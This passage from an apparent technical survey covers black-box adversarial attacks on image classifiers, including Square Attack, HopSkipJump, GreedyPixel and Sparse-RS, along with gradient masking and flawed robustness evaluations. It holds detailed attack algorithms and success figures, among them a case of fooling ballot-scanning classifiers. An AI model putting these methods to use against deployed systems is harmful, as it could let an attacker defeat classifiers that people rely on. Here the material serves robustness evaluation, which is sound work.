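1. The program takes the current side length h from a fixed schedule and picks a random position for a square of h by h pixels.
2. For each colour channel it picks either +2ε or −2ε at random, and adds that amount to every value of the channel inside the square.
3. It clips the result, so that every value is within ε of the original image and between 0 and 1.
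4. It submits the new image to the model and computes the margin loss. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the program keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it.

After a step of 2ε, the program clips each pixel value to within ε of its original, so the change never exceeds the budget. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a pixel value that was originally 0.50 is now 0.55. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0.45, the lower limit. Adding 0.10 gives 0.65, which the program clips back to 0.55. Each proposal therefore either switches a value from one limit to the other or leaves it unchanged. The search considers only these extremes because successful ℓ∞ attacks usually change nearly every value by the full budget, as Andriushchenko and colleagues observed.

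The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as APGD shortens its steps. Each square covers 5% of the image at first, and in a run of 10,000 iterations the program halves this share eight times, at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, the side length falls from 50 pixels to 3.

The search begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a randomly chosen colour change that uses the full budget. Convolutional networks, the most common type of image classifier at the time, are especially sensitive to this pattern. On one of them, VGG-16-BN, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

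Squares suit these networks because each convolutional filter processes small square patches of pixels. A change can affect a filter's output most if it covers the whole patch. For example, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete 3-by-3 patches, while a 3-by-12 rectangle of the same area contains only 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none. This argument applies only to the network's first layer, so it needed experimental support.

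Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design choices on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per value | Uniform noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
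| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Uniform noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The full method needed 73 queries on average, against about 400 for scattered pixels with independent signs. Most of the gain came from grouping the pixels into a square and moving each colour channel in one direction. The stripes mainly helped with the easier images, which is why they more than halved the median query count but lowered the average by only a fifth. Every variant had a failure rate of 0.0%, so on this undefended network the design affected only the attack's speed.

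Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search on a smooth function eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Their convergence proof ignores the perturbation budget. It applies to the variant that took 153 queries, which uses squares with a separate sign for each value, but not to the final method.

They then compared Square Attack with other score-based attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks, again with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The other attacks included Bandits, which comes from *Prior Convictions*; SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each part of the gradient; Parsimonious, which searches over a fixed grid of squares; and DFO, which uses an evolutionary algorithm.

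| Attack | Failure rate: Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN | Average queries: Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | – | – | 722 | – | – |
| DFO (CMA version) | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 630 | 270 | 219 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

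The averages count only successful attacks, so if anything they understate the queries needed by methods that fail on the hardest images. The attacks were untargeted, so the numbers are not comparable with the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed to produce a particular wrong class. The perturbation limit was also more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and none of the networks had any defence.

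Square Attack's lead was smaller under the ℓ2 norm, where all pixels share one budget and the attack has to reduce the change in one part of the image to increase it in another. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3. A later large comparison by Zheng and colleagues supports the main result. It found Square Attack the best of the random-search methods and SignHunter the best of those that estimate gradients.

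### Searching with labels alone

The predicted label changes only at the decision boundary, which separates images that the model puts in different classes. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually all return the same label, so a search that starts there can't tell which changes lead toward the boundary. A label-only attack therefore starts with a misclassified image and tries to bring it closer to the original, instead of staying within the budget and trying to cause a misclassification, as a score-based attack does. It succeeds if the final image is still misclassified and within ε of the original.

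The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the model's predicted labels to guide a random walk. It starts from a noise image that the model classifies differently from the original. At each step, it moves in a random direction while staying the same distance from the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack moves slightly closer to the original and checks again. It undoes any move that restores the correct label.

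The attack adjusts its step length based on how many of its random sideways moves remain misclassified. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at close range, so about half of the short moves along it should remain misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, and only slightly larger ones than DeepFool. But it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, whereas DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and computed 37 gradients. Much of the waste came from rejected moves, which the Boundary Attack throws away.

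Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the rejected moves as well. Each iteration of their attack has three stages.

The attack first finds the decision boundary by bisection, checking the label of the point halfway between the original image and the misclassified one. If the model misclassifies the midpoint, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the original. Otherwise, it lies between the midpoint and the misclassified image. Each query halves the remaining interval, so the search takes only 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image at the precision used for the ℓ2 norm.

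Next, the attack makes B small random moves from the boundary point and averages them:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the new image and −1 if it does not. A move that leads to a misclassification thus counts in favour of its direction, and any other move counts against it. The average points away from the boundary, into the misclassified region. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of iterations.

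Finally, the attack takes a large step in this direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result. It then bisects again between this result and the original image to find a new point on the boundary, usually closer to the original.

The averaging saved many queries. On an ordinary ResNet for CIFAR-10, the median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 5,000 queries it was 0.21, well below the usual limit of 0.5, while the Boundary Attack was still at 2.34. By 20,000 queries the distances were 0.13 and 0.27. The averaging attack can still get stuck, because the theory guarantees only that it reaches a point where no small move along the boundary helps.

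Some label-only attacks do not keep returning to the boundary. *Triangle Attack* (2021) argues that attacks need not do so. When bisection was added to its method, the success rate generally fell as bisection used more queries. Other attacks choose a direction from the original image, measure the distance to the boundary along it, and then search for a direction with a shorter distance. RayS, the label-only attack with its own leaderboard, limits this search to a discrete set of directions, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same objective.

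### Turning labels into a score

Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing scores. They make many copies of the current image, add small random noise to each, and record the label the model gives each copy. If the attacker sees only the top label, the substitute score is the share of copies that the model puts in the target class. An image that gets the target label on 35 of 50 copies is more securely in that class than one that gets it on 30, even if both have the same label without noise. The attacker can then estimate the gradient of this score with the same formula as before.

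The method works because averaging over 50 noisy copies of a picture turns an abrupt change of label into a gradual one. This only helps very close to the boundary between labels, because the noise changes each value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Farther away, all 50 copies get the same label. The attack therefore starts with a picture from the target class and gradually brings it closer to the original, keeping the target label throughout.

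An attack that sees only labels needs a very large number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies to compute each score and 50 scores to estimate each gradient, or 2,500 queries per estimate. The attack reached the target class on 90% of 100 ImageNet pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is more than 200 times as many as their attack with full scores needed. An attack that saw only the top label and its probability needed 49,624.

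### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker with a surrogate model can use it to decide which queries to make. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks combining a surrogate with queries performed best overall, both among score-based attacks and among label-only ones. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent example, which changes one pixel at a time.

GreedyPixel first computes the gradient of the margin loss on the surrogate and ranks the pixels by gradient size. It then goes through the target image's pixels in that order. Each of a pixel's three colour values can move up or down by the full budget, which gives eight combinations. The attack submits all eight to the target model and keeps the one with the lowest margin loss, but only if that loss is lower than before. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries.

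Restricting the search to extreme values is a reasonable shortcut, since Wang and colleagues found that 70.43% of the changes in 1,000 AutoAttack adversarial examples used the full ℓ∞ budget. Contrary to their claim, changing a single pixel may still lower the loss after one full pass, because changing a later pixel can alter the best choice for an earlier one. Only a full pass that leaves every pixel unchanged shows that no such improvement remains.

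With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, GreedyPixel fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on all 1,000 test images, using 1,997 queries on average. It succeeded less often on ImageNet because the limit of 20,000 queries let it try only 2,500 of each image's 50,176 pixels. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 60.0% of images and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on convolution, on 37.8%. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 400,000 queries, the success rate on the ResNet-50 rose to 99.9%.

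Most of GreedyPixel's success came from its queries rather than the surrogate. When the pixels were in random order instead of ranked by the surrogate, the attack still fooled the CIFAR-10 network every time, using 2,220 queries on average, and its success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 60.0% to 54.9%. Ranking the pixels by the target's own gradient raised the ResNet-50 rate to 86.1%, so a better surrogate could help considerably.

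GreedyPixel succeeded 14.0% to 21.3% of the time on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, within half a percentage point of AutoAttack on each, which is a strong result for an attack without access to the target's gradients. Wang and colleagues call it the strongest black-box attack to date, but they did not compare it with Square Attack on its own, and another combined attack, MCG, fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 99.5% of the time with only 745 queries.

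### Which attacks need a slope?

An attack that estimates gradients from confidence scores needs those scores to change informatively over very small distances. If the scores are flat around an image, the differences are zero or lost in rounding, and the estimate fails for the same reason as the true gradient. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* points out that many robust training methods create such flat regions, and that randomness inside a model also disrupts the estimates. The substitute score of Ilyas and colleagues avoids the problem of flat confidence scores, but it must also vary around the image, which it does only near the decision boundary.

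Random search compares images that differ by as much as 2ε in every value of a square, so it can jump across a flat or jagged region that would stop a gradient attack. This helps explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues found it more effective than PGD on some models with masked gradients. GreedyPixel doesn't need the target's gradient either, since it uses the surrogate's gradient, and only to order the pixels. Both attacks still need scores that vary, because no proposed image would lower the loss if the model returned exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others every time.

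Label-only attacks can work even when the scores don't change at all around the original image. The Boundary Attack needs only to know which side of the decision boundary an image is on, although it progresses faster where the boundary is smooth. HopSkipJump depends more on smoothness, because its gradient estimate is reliable only if the boundary is nearly flat over the distance of its random moves. But the boundary can be smooth even if those scores are constant. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested HopSkipJump on a handwritten-digit classifier trained with defensive distillation, which makes the scores saturate. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.

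Randomness was more of an obstacle. A classifier that takes a vote over random variations of each image gave unpredictable labels near the boundary, so they had to make the bisection less precise to keep the attack stable. They also suggest that a model could hinder all label-only attacks of this kind by returning "unknown" for low-confidence inputs, which would replace the sharp boundary with a wide band.

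## Why can an attack with less information succeed where a white-box test failed?

PGD relies only on the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples. If that gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD stalls, however many adversarial examples lie within the perturbation budget. This problem, called gradient masking, can leave the model's outputs unchanged, so an attack that uses only those outputs may still find the examples.

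Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. Other networks develop gradients that point the wrong way during training, although nothing in their design forces this. In both cases the designers may not notice, because the only symptom is a good robustness score.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

A defence has shattered gradients if it contains an operation without a useful derivative. JPEG compression, which some researchers apply to images before classifying them, is an example because it rounds numbers. Rounding is flat except for sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore has no gradient to show which pixels to change, although a slightly larger move would cross a jump and change the model's output. Numerical errors can also shatter the gradient of a network whose operations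 are all smooth.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness inside the defence. If the defence resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed at one size may point the wrong way at the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences adjust a picture many times in a loop before classifying it, and the gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per step. Over a hundred steps, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, while factors of 1.5 enlarge it about 4 · 10¹⁷ times.

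Athalye and colleagues looked for these problems in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven within the designers' stated budgets, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences with working gradients both used adversarial training. The sample comes from one conference in the field's early years, so the problem may be more or less common now.

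All the successful attacks were white-box. When an operation that shattered the gradient barely changed the image, as JPEG compression does, Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation to get the model's output but treated its derivative as 1 when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that ran a loop, they searched only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they could leave the loop out of the calculation. The original testers had the information they needed to break these defences, but they used it poorly in their attacks.

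### The scale of the logits

The cross-entropy gradient can vanish just because a model's logits are large, which is the problem that the DLR loss was designed to avoid. A classifier with two classes shows how. Let the margin m be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the image x is

∇ₓL = −[1 / (1 + eᵐ)] · ∇ₓm.

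The factor in square brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. At a margin of 2 it is about 0.12. Multiplying the gradient by 0.12 doesn't change the sign of any entry, and PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs, so the attack is unaffected.

Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the model's adversarial examples unchanged, but it raises the margin to 200 and shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of the margin grows only a hundredfold, which makes almost no difference. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 · 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero and PGD stays where it started.

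An attack that directly lowers the margin avoids this problem, because its gradient doesn't contain the vanishing factor. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the sign of any component of that gradient, so PGD takes the same steps. Square Attack also compares margins, so if it has access to the logits, it keeps and rejects the same changes on the original and scaled models.

Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

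The same model classifies 81.30% of unchanged test images correctly. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but fell to 47.99% under Square Attack. White-box APGD reduced accuracy further, to 41.16%, when it used the targeted DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. A tester who saw only the first two attacks' results could wrongly conclude that black-box attacks have a special advantage against this model. The model's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had not relied on APGD with cross-entropy.

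This pattern is common in Croce and Hein's results. On seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 models they tested under the ℓ∞ norm, Square Attack left a lower accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy. On six of those seven, APGD with the targeted DLR loss left a lower accuracy than Square Attack, by between 6 and 37 percentage points, so the first white-box attack had done worse because of its loss function. The exception was the model by Xiao and colleagues that prompted RobustBench's warning.

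### Ballot classifiers with no defence

Gradients can vanish even if nobody has tried to make the model robust. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They considered an attacker who prints the ballots and adds faint patterns to empty bubbles so that the counting machine reads them as votes.

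They first ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images on a ResNet-20 trained on the simpler of two greyscale datasets. It was zero for all the filled bubbles on a small convolutional network, and never zero on a support vector machine, a much simpler linear model.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause by working through the last layer of the ResNet-20 for two similar-looking marks. For one, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of nearly 98, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 · 10⁻⁴³. That is below the range that 32-bit numbers cover at full precision, and the gradient came out as zero. For the other, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, and the wrong class's probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ was large enough to give a nonzero gradient. The problem can get worse on graphics processors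 that use a less precise number format to save time.

They repaired the attack by changing the loss. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, the margin. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD for a ResNet-20 trained on the harder dataset, which includes partly filled bubbles.

| Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
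| Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results cannot reflect the model's true robustness. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, so a working attack should always succeed. The two losses gave identical results at every budget on the support vector machine, whose gradients had not vanished.

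Mahmood and colleagues believe this is the first report of masked gradients in undefended classifiers. Their white-box attack had failed on 17% to 65% of the images, depending on the budget, but it succeeded on all of them when it used the margin as its loss. This fix required no black-box queries or surrogate model.

### When the scores are flat as well

Very large logits can also defeat an attack that uses confidence scores. Suppose a service returns probabilities for two classes to four decimal places. Whenever the margin between the logits is above about 10, it returns 1.0000 for the correct class and 0.0000 for the other. A change that lowers the margin from 200 to 20 brings the attack much closer to success, but a random search discards it because the scores stay the same. An attack that could read the logits would detect the improvement. A label-only attack is unaffected, because multiplying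 the logits by a constant doesn't move the point where the label changes.

A defence that Alfarra and colleagues published in 2022 creates such flat scores by design. It takes the label the classifier predicts, adjusts the picture in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in that label, and then classifies the adjusted picture. This is meant to counteract attacks that try to lower the confidence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out that making a classifier more confident in its prediction doesn't change the prediction. The decision boundary therefore stays the same, apart from rare numerical errors, and the defence can't add any real robustness. It can only make adversarial examples harder to find, for score-based attacks as well as for PGD.

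The defence's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, the label-only attack, with 10,000 queries per image and got 66.6%, both with the defence and on the underlying classifier without it. They also ran APGD, a gradient attack, on the underlying classifier and submitted the resulting images to the defended one. This lowered the accuracy of both to 63.7%.

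The designers had also tried label-only attacks, and measured 86.0% accuracy under attack both with and without the defence, close to the 88.0% on unchanged images. Croce and colleagues suspect that the designers used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early. Even an attack that the defence can't affect is a poor test if it barely works on the undefended model.

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) added the same defence to three other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the resulting robust accuracies.

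| Underlying model | AutoAttack, with defence | RayS, with defence | RayS, without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAAT, ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 56.93% | 56.74% |
| DAJAT, ResNet-18 | 75.51% | 60.14% | 59.94% |
| TRADES-AWP, WideResNet | 75.74% | 61.75% | 61.68% |

RayS beat AutoAttack by more than 12 points each time, and the defence changed RayS's results by at most 0.2 points. Square Attack, which needs the model's scores, left accuracy at 78.51% when run alone on the second model, higher than AutoAttack did. A tester who used Square Attack as the only black-box check would have missed the problem.

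### Square Attack against PGD

The best-known cases of a black-box attack beating PGD come from the paper in which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced Square Attack. The targets were small networks and defences from 2017 and 2018, so these cases are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful because the paper reports results for several black-box attacks on the same models.

One target was the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ changes on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under the ℓ2 norm, where PGD was already known to suffer from gradient masking. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image. SimBA is a score-based attack that tries small changes along a fixed set of directions. The table gives robust accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets.

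| Attack | Budget 2.0 | Budget 2.5 | Budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, PGD left the model with 69.2% accuracy using one random start and 36.0% using 100, whereas a single run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%. SignHunter has the same access to the model as Square Attack but left 94.9%, so having less information was not an advantage in itself.

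SignHunter failed because it changes every pixel by the same amount, which spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a budget of 2.5 allows a change of only about 0.09 to each. The network gets most digits right even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.3, so it easily withstands changes this small. The same budget could turn six black pixels completely white, and Square Attack's ℓ2 version can concentrate its changes in this way.

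SimBA can concentrate its changes too, but it can't undo a bad one, because each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Bandits estimates the gradient from scores. It was no better than single-start PGD at the smallest budget, but slightly better than PGD with 100 starts at the two larger ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two defences from 2018 under the ℓ∞ norm. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Other researchers had already broken both with PGD, using up to 10,000 random starts. The next table gives robust accuracies at budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. "Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

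| Model | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

Square Attack beat single-start PGD on all four models, using one run of up to 20,000 queries. PGD with many starts beat Square Attack on three of them. Since the extra starts helped so much, the gradients of these models were probably nonzero but led to an adversarial example from only a few starting points. Square Attack's advantage here was that it gave a roughly correct answer without thousands of PGD restarts, which few testers would have thought to run.

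The gap was much smaller on adversarially trained MNIST networks at the usual ℓ∞ test budget of 0.3. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the best white-box attack at the time reduced accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack brought the lowest known accuracy under attack down from 93.33% to 92.58%. This took 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per digit.

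### Tests that were white-box in name

Some early white-box tests failed simply because they relied heavily on attacks that left out the defence. Uesato and colleagues found this when they re-examined several defences that process an image before classifying it. These attacks were computed from the classifier's weights without the processing step, then transferred to the defended classifier.

Uesato and colleagues attacked two of the defences using SPSA, a score-based method. It is similar to the gradient estimate of Ilyas and colleagues, but it moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down at random. Each comparison uses two images that are a measurable distance apart, so their scores can differ even where the derivative is zero.

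A defence that used JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet under a transfer attack with a budget of 2/255, while the undefended classifier kept none. SPSA, applied to the compression and the classifier together, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

The other was PixelDefend, which alters each image to make it more typical of the training data. The gradient vanishes as it passes through this long process. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of its original tests, a transfer attack, but only about 10% under SPSA. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient against the same defence at almost the same budget and reduced its accuracy to 9%. The two teams' implementations differed, so the figures may be this close partly by luck. Still, both white-box and black-box searches found many adversarial examples against PixelDefend.

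The ImageNet defence that fell from 75% to 0% was a denoising network. Its designers described their test as white-box, but they built the adversarial examples on the classifier without the denoiser. The denoiser doesn't block gradients, so Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the whole system. In this case, the successful attack used more information than the designers' test.

The settings of standard software can also spoil a test. SODEF, a defence by Kang and colleagues, adds a layer to a robust classifier that is meant to keep small changes from growing. Part of its original evaluation ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and then tested SODEF on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it fails to fool the classifier. The underlying classifier was already fairly robust, so most of the images in this test were unchanged. Croce and colleagues measured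 60.9% robust accuracy in this way. They then transferred the most damaging version of each image that APGD had found, whether or not it had fooled the underlying classifier, and accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier without SODEF.

Kulkarni and Weng also tested SODEF, on a different classifier, and cite Square Attack's result as a sign of masked gradients. Accuracy was 64.11% under AutoAttack and 59.54% under Square Attack alone. This comparison is hard to interpret because AutoAttack includes Square Attack and should never do worse than it. A longer AutoAttack run, with more steps and restarts, lowered accuracy to 55.09%, so the standard run had at least stopped too early.

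### What a black-box success proves

A white-box attacker can submit any image that a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack breaks an image that a white-box attack failed to break on the same model and within the same budget, the white-box test failed on that image. Athalye and colleagues list this result as a sign of masked gradients, along with other checks that compare attacks of different strengths.

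The result doesn't identify the cause, and the model may still have some robustness. The gradients of the model by Atzmon and colleagues vanished almost completely, yet it kept 40.22% accuracy under all of AutoAttack, while PixelDefend kept almost none.

The number of images on which only the black-box attack succeeds also matters. Uesato and colleagues compared white-box PGD with black-box SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. So few failures suggest that PGD's search was merely imperfect, rather than that the gradient was broken. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a similar check on a model trained with extra unlabelled images. Accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and the two attacks ended at nearly the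 same loss for most images. Both papers reasonably cite these results as evidence against gradient masking.

A black-box attack's failure to beat a white-box test is weaker evidence against gradient masking than a success would be for it. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left robust accuracy at 53.10%, well above the 47.04% they had reported, so it gave no reason to doubt their figure. AutoAttack then lowered robust accuracy to 44.04%, almost entirely through better white-box attacks.

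A poor choice of black-box attack can be much more misleading. Suppose a tester had checked the MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 using single-start PGD, a white-box attack, and SignHunter, a black-box one. PGD would have left accuracy at 69.2% and SignHunter at 94.9%. A white-box attack should be the stronger one when gradients work, so the tester would have had no warning that the true accuracy under attack was at most 2.4%.

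## Which attacks escape because they change the input in a way the benchmark does not test?

Even an accurate robustness score can be a poor guide to attacks that change the image in ways the benchmark does not test. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same network to 5.9% by changing at most 20 pixels in each image, each to any colour.

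Both figures can be right. A pixel that goes from black to white moves 255 brightness steps, about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, so AutoAttack could not have tried this change however well it searched. This failure differs from gradient masking, in which the missed examples lie within the tested budget. The network had learned to withstand small changes to every pixel, but this gave it little protection against large changes to 2% of them.

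### Ten pixels or ten brightness steps

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) is an early comparison of the two kinds of change. Both of its black-box attacks use an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate changes and concentrates on those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct class. The few-pixel attack limits how many pixels change. It describes each pixel with five numbers, two for position and three for colour, so an attack on ten pixels searches over only 50 numbers. The threshold attack limits the size of each change and must search over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

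At level 10, the few-pixel attack may change ten pixels by any amount, and the threshold attack may change every value by up to ten brightness steps. The table gives attack success rates on 100 images per model.

| Model | Attack | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | Few-pixel | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Standard ResNet | Threshold | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
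| Adversarially trained ResNet | Few-pixel | 22% | 52% | 66% | 86% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | Threshold | 3% | 12% | 25% | 57% |

Adversarial training reduced the threshold attack's success at level 10 from 83% to 57% but made no real difference to the few-pixel attack. Kotyan and Vargas attribute this to the training examples, which came from PGD with an ℓ∞ budget. The few-pixel attack's 86% is harder to compare with the threshold attack's 57%, since there is no reason to think that ten pixels and ten brightness steps are equally severe.

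On the standard ResNet, the two attacks had almost the same success rate at level 10, but for about 17% of the images, only one attack succeeded. Some of those images may have had adversarial versions of both kinds, but the search found only one.

With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. The drop from 83% to 57% is too large to be due to chance, but many smaller differences in the paper could be. When Kotyan and Vargas attacked the standard ResNet on a different set of images, changing a single pixel succeeded 29% of the time, not 12%.

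On the second set of images in the same experiments, PGD fooled the standard ResNet 55% of the time with a budget of 8 brightness steps, while the threshold attack fooled it 77% of the time with a budget of only 5. PGD's optimisation must therefore have missed many adversarial examples within its own budget, so the paper is a poor guide to how white-box and black-box attacks compare.

Kotyan and Vargas conclude that a robustness test needs both the ℓ0 and the ℓ∞ norm. They reject ℓ1 (the sum of all the changes) and ℓ2 because neither controls how a change spreads over the image, so a small total can still make a picture unrecognisable. Their example has an ℓ2 length of 356 brightness steps, or about 1.4 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. This is almost three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the example is not evidence against the standard test. Their results support testing more than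 one norm but don't show that these two are enough, and attacks that move pixels suggest they aren't.

### Random search over pixels

The few-pixel attack that most researchers now use comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*. It applies random search, the method behind Square Attack, to a budget of k pixels:

1. The program picks k pixels at random and gives each a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each either fully on or fully off.
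2. It restores some of these pixels to their original colours and changes the same number of new ones.
3. It keeps the new image if the margin loss has fallen, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

The program repeats the last two steps up to a query limit, usually 10,000, and swaps fewer pixels at a time as it goes on.

Croce and colleagues compared this attack with PGD₀, a white-box version of PGD that cuts the change back to k pixels after each step, and with CornerSearch, an older black-box attack. They let each attack change up to 50 pixels in an ImageNet image, about 0.1% of the image, and up to 24 in a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives robust accuracies.

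| Attack | VGG, ImageNet | ResNet, ImageNet | ℓ2-trained, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1-trained, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ (white-box) | 13.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| CornerSearch (black-box) | 18.0% | 28.0% | 40.7% | 35.1% |
| Sparse-RS (black-box) | 1.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% | 19.0% |

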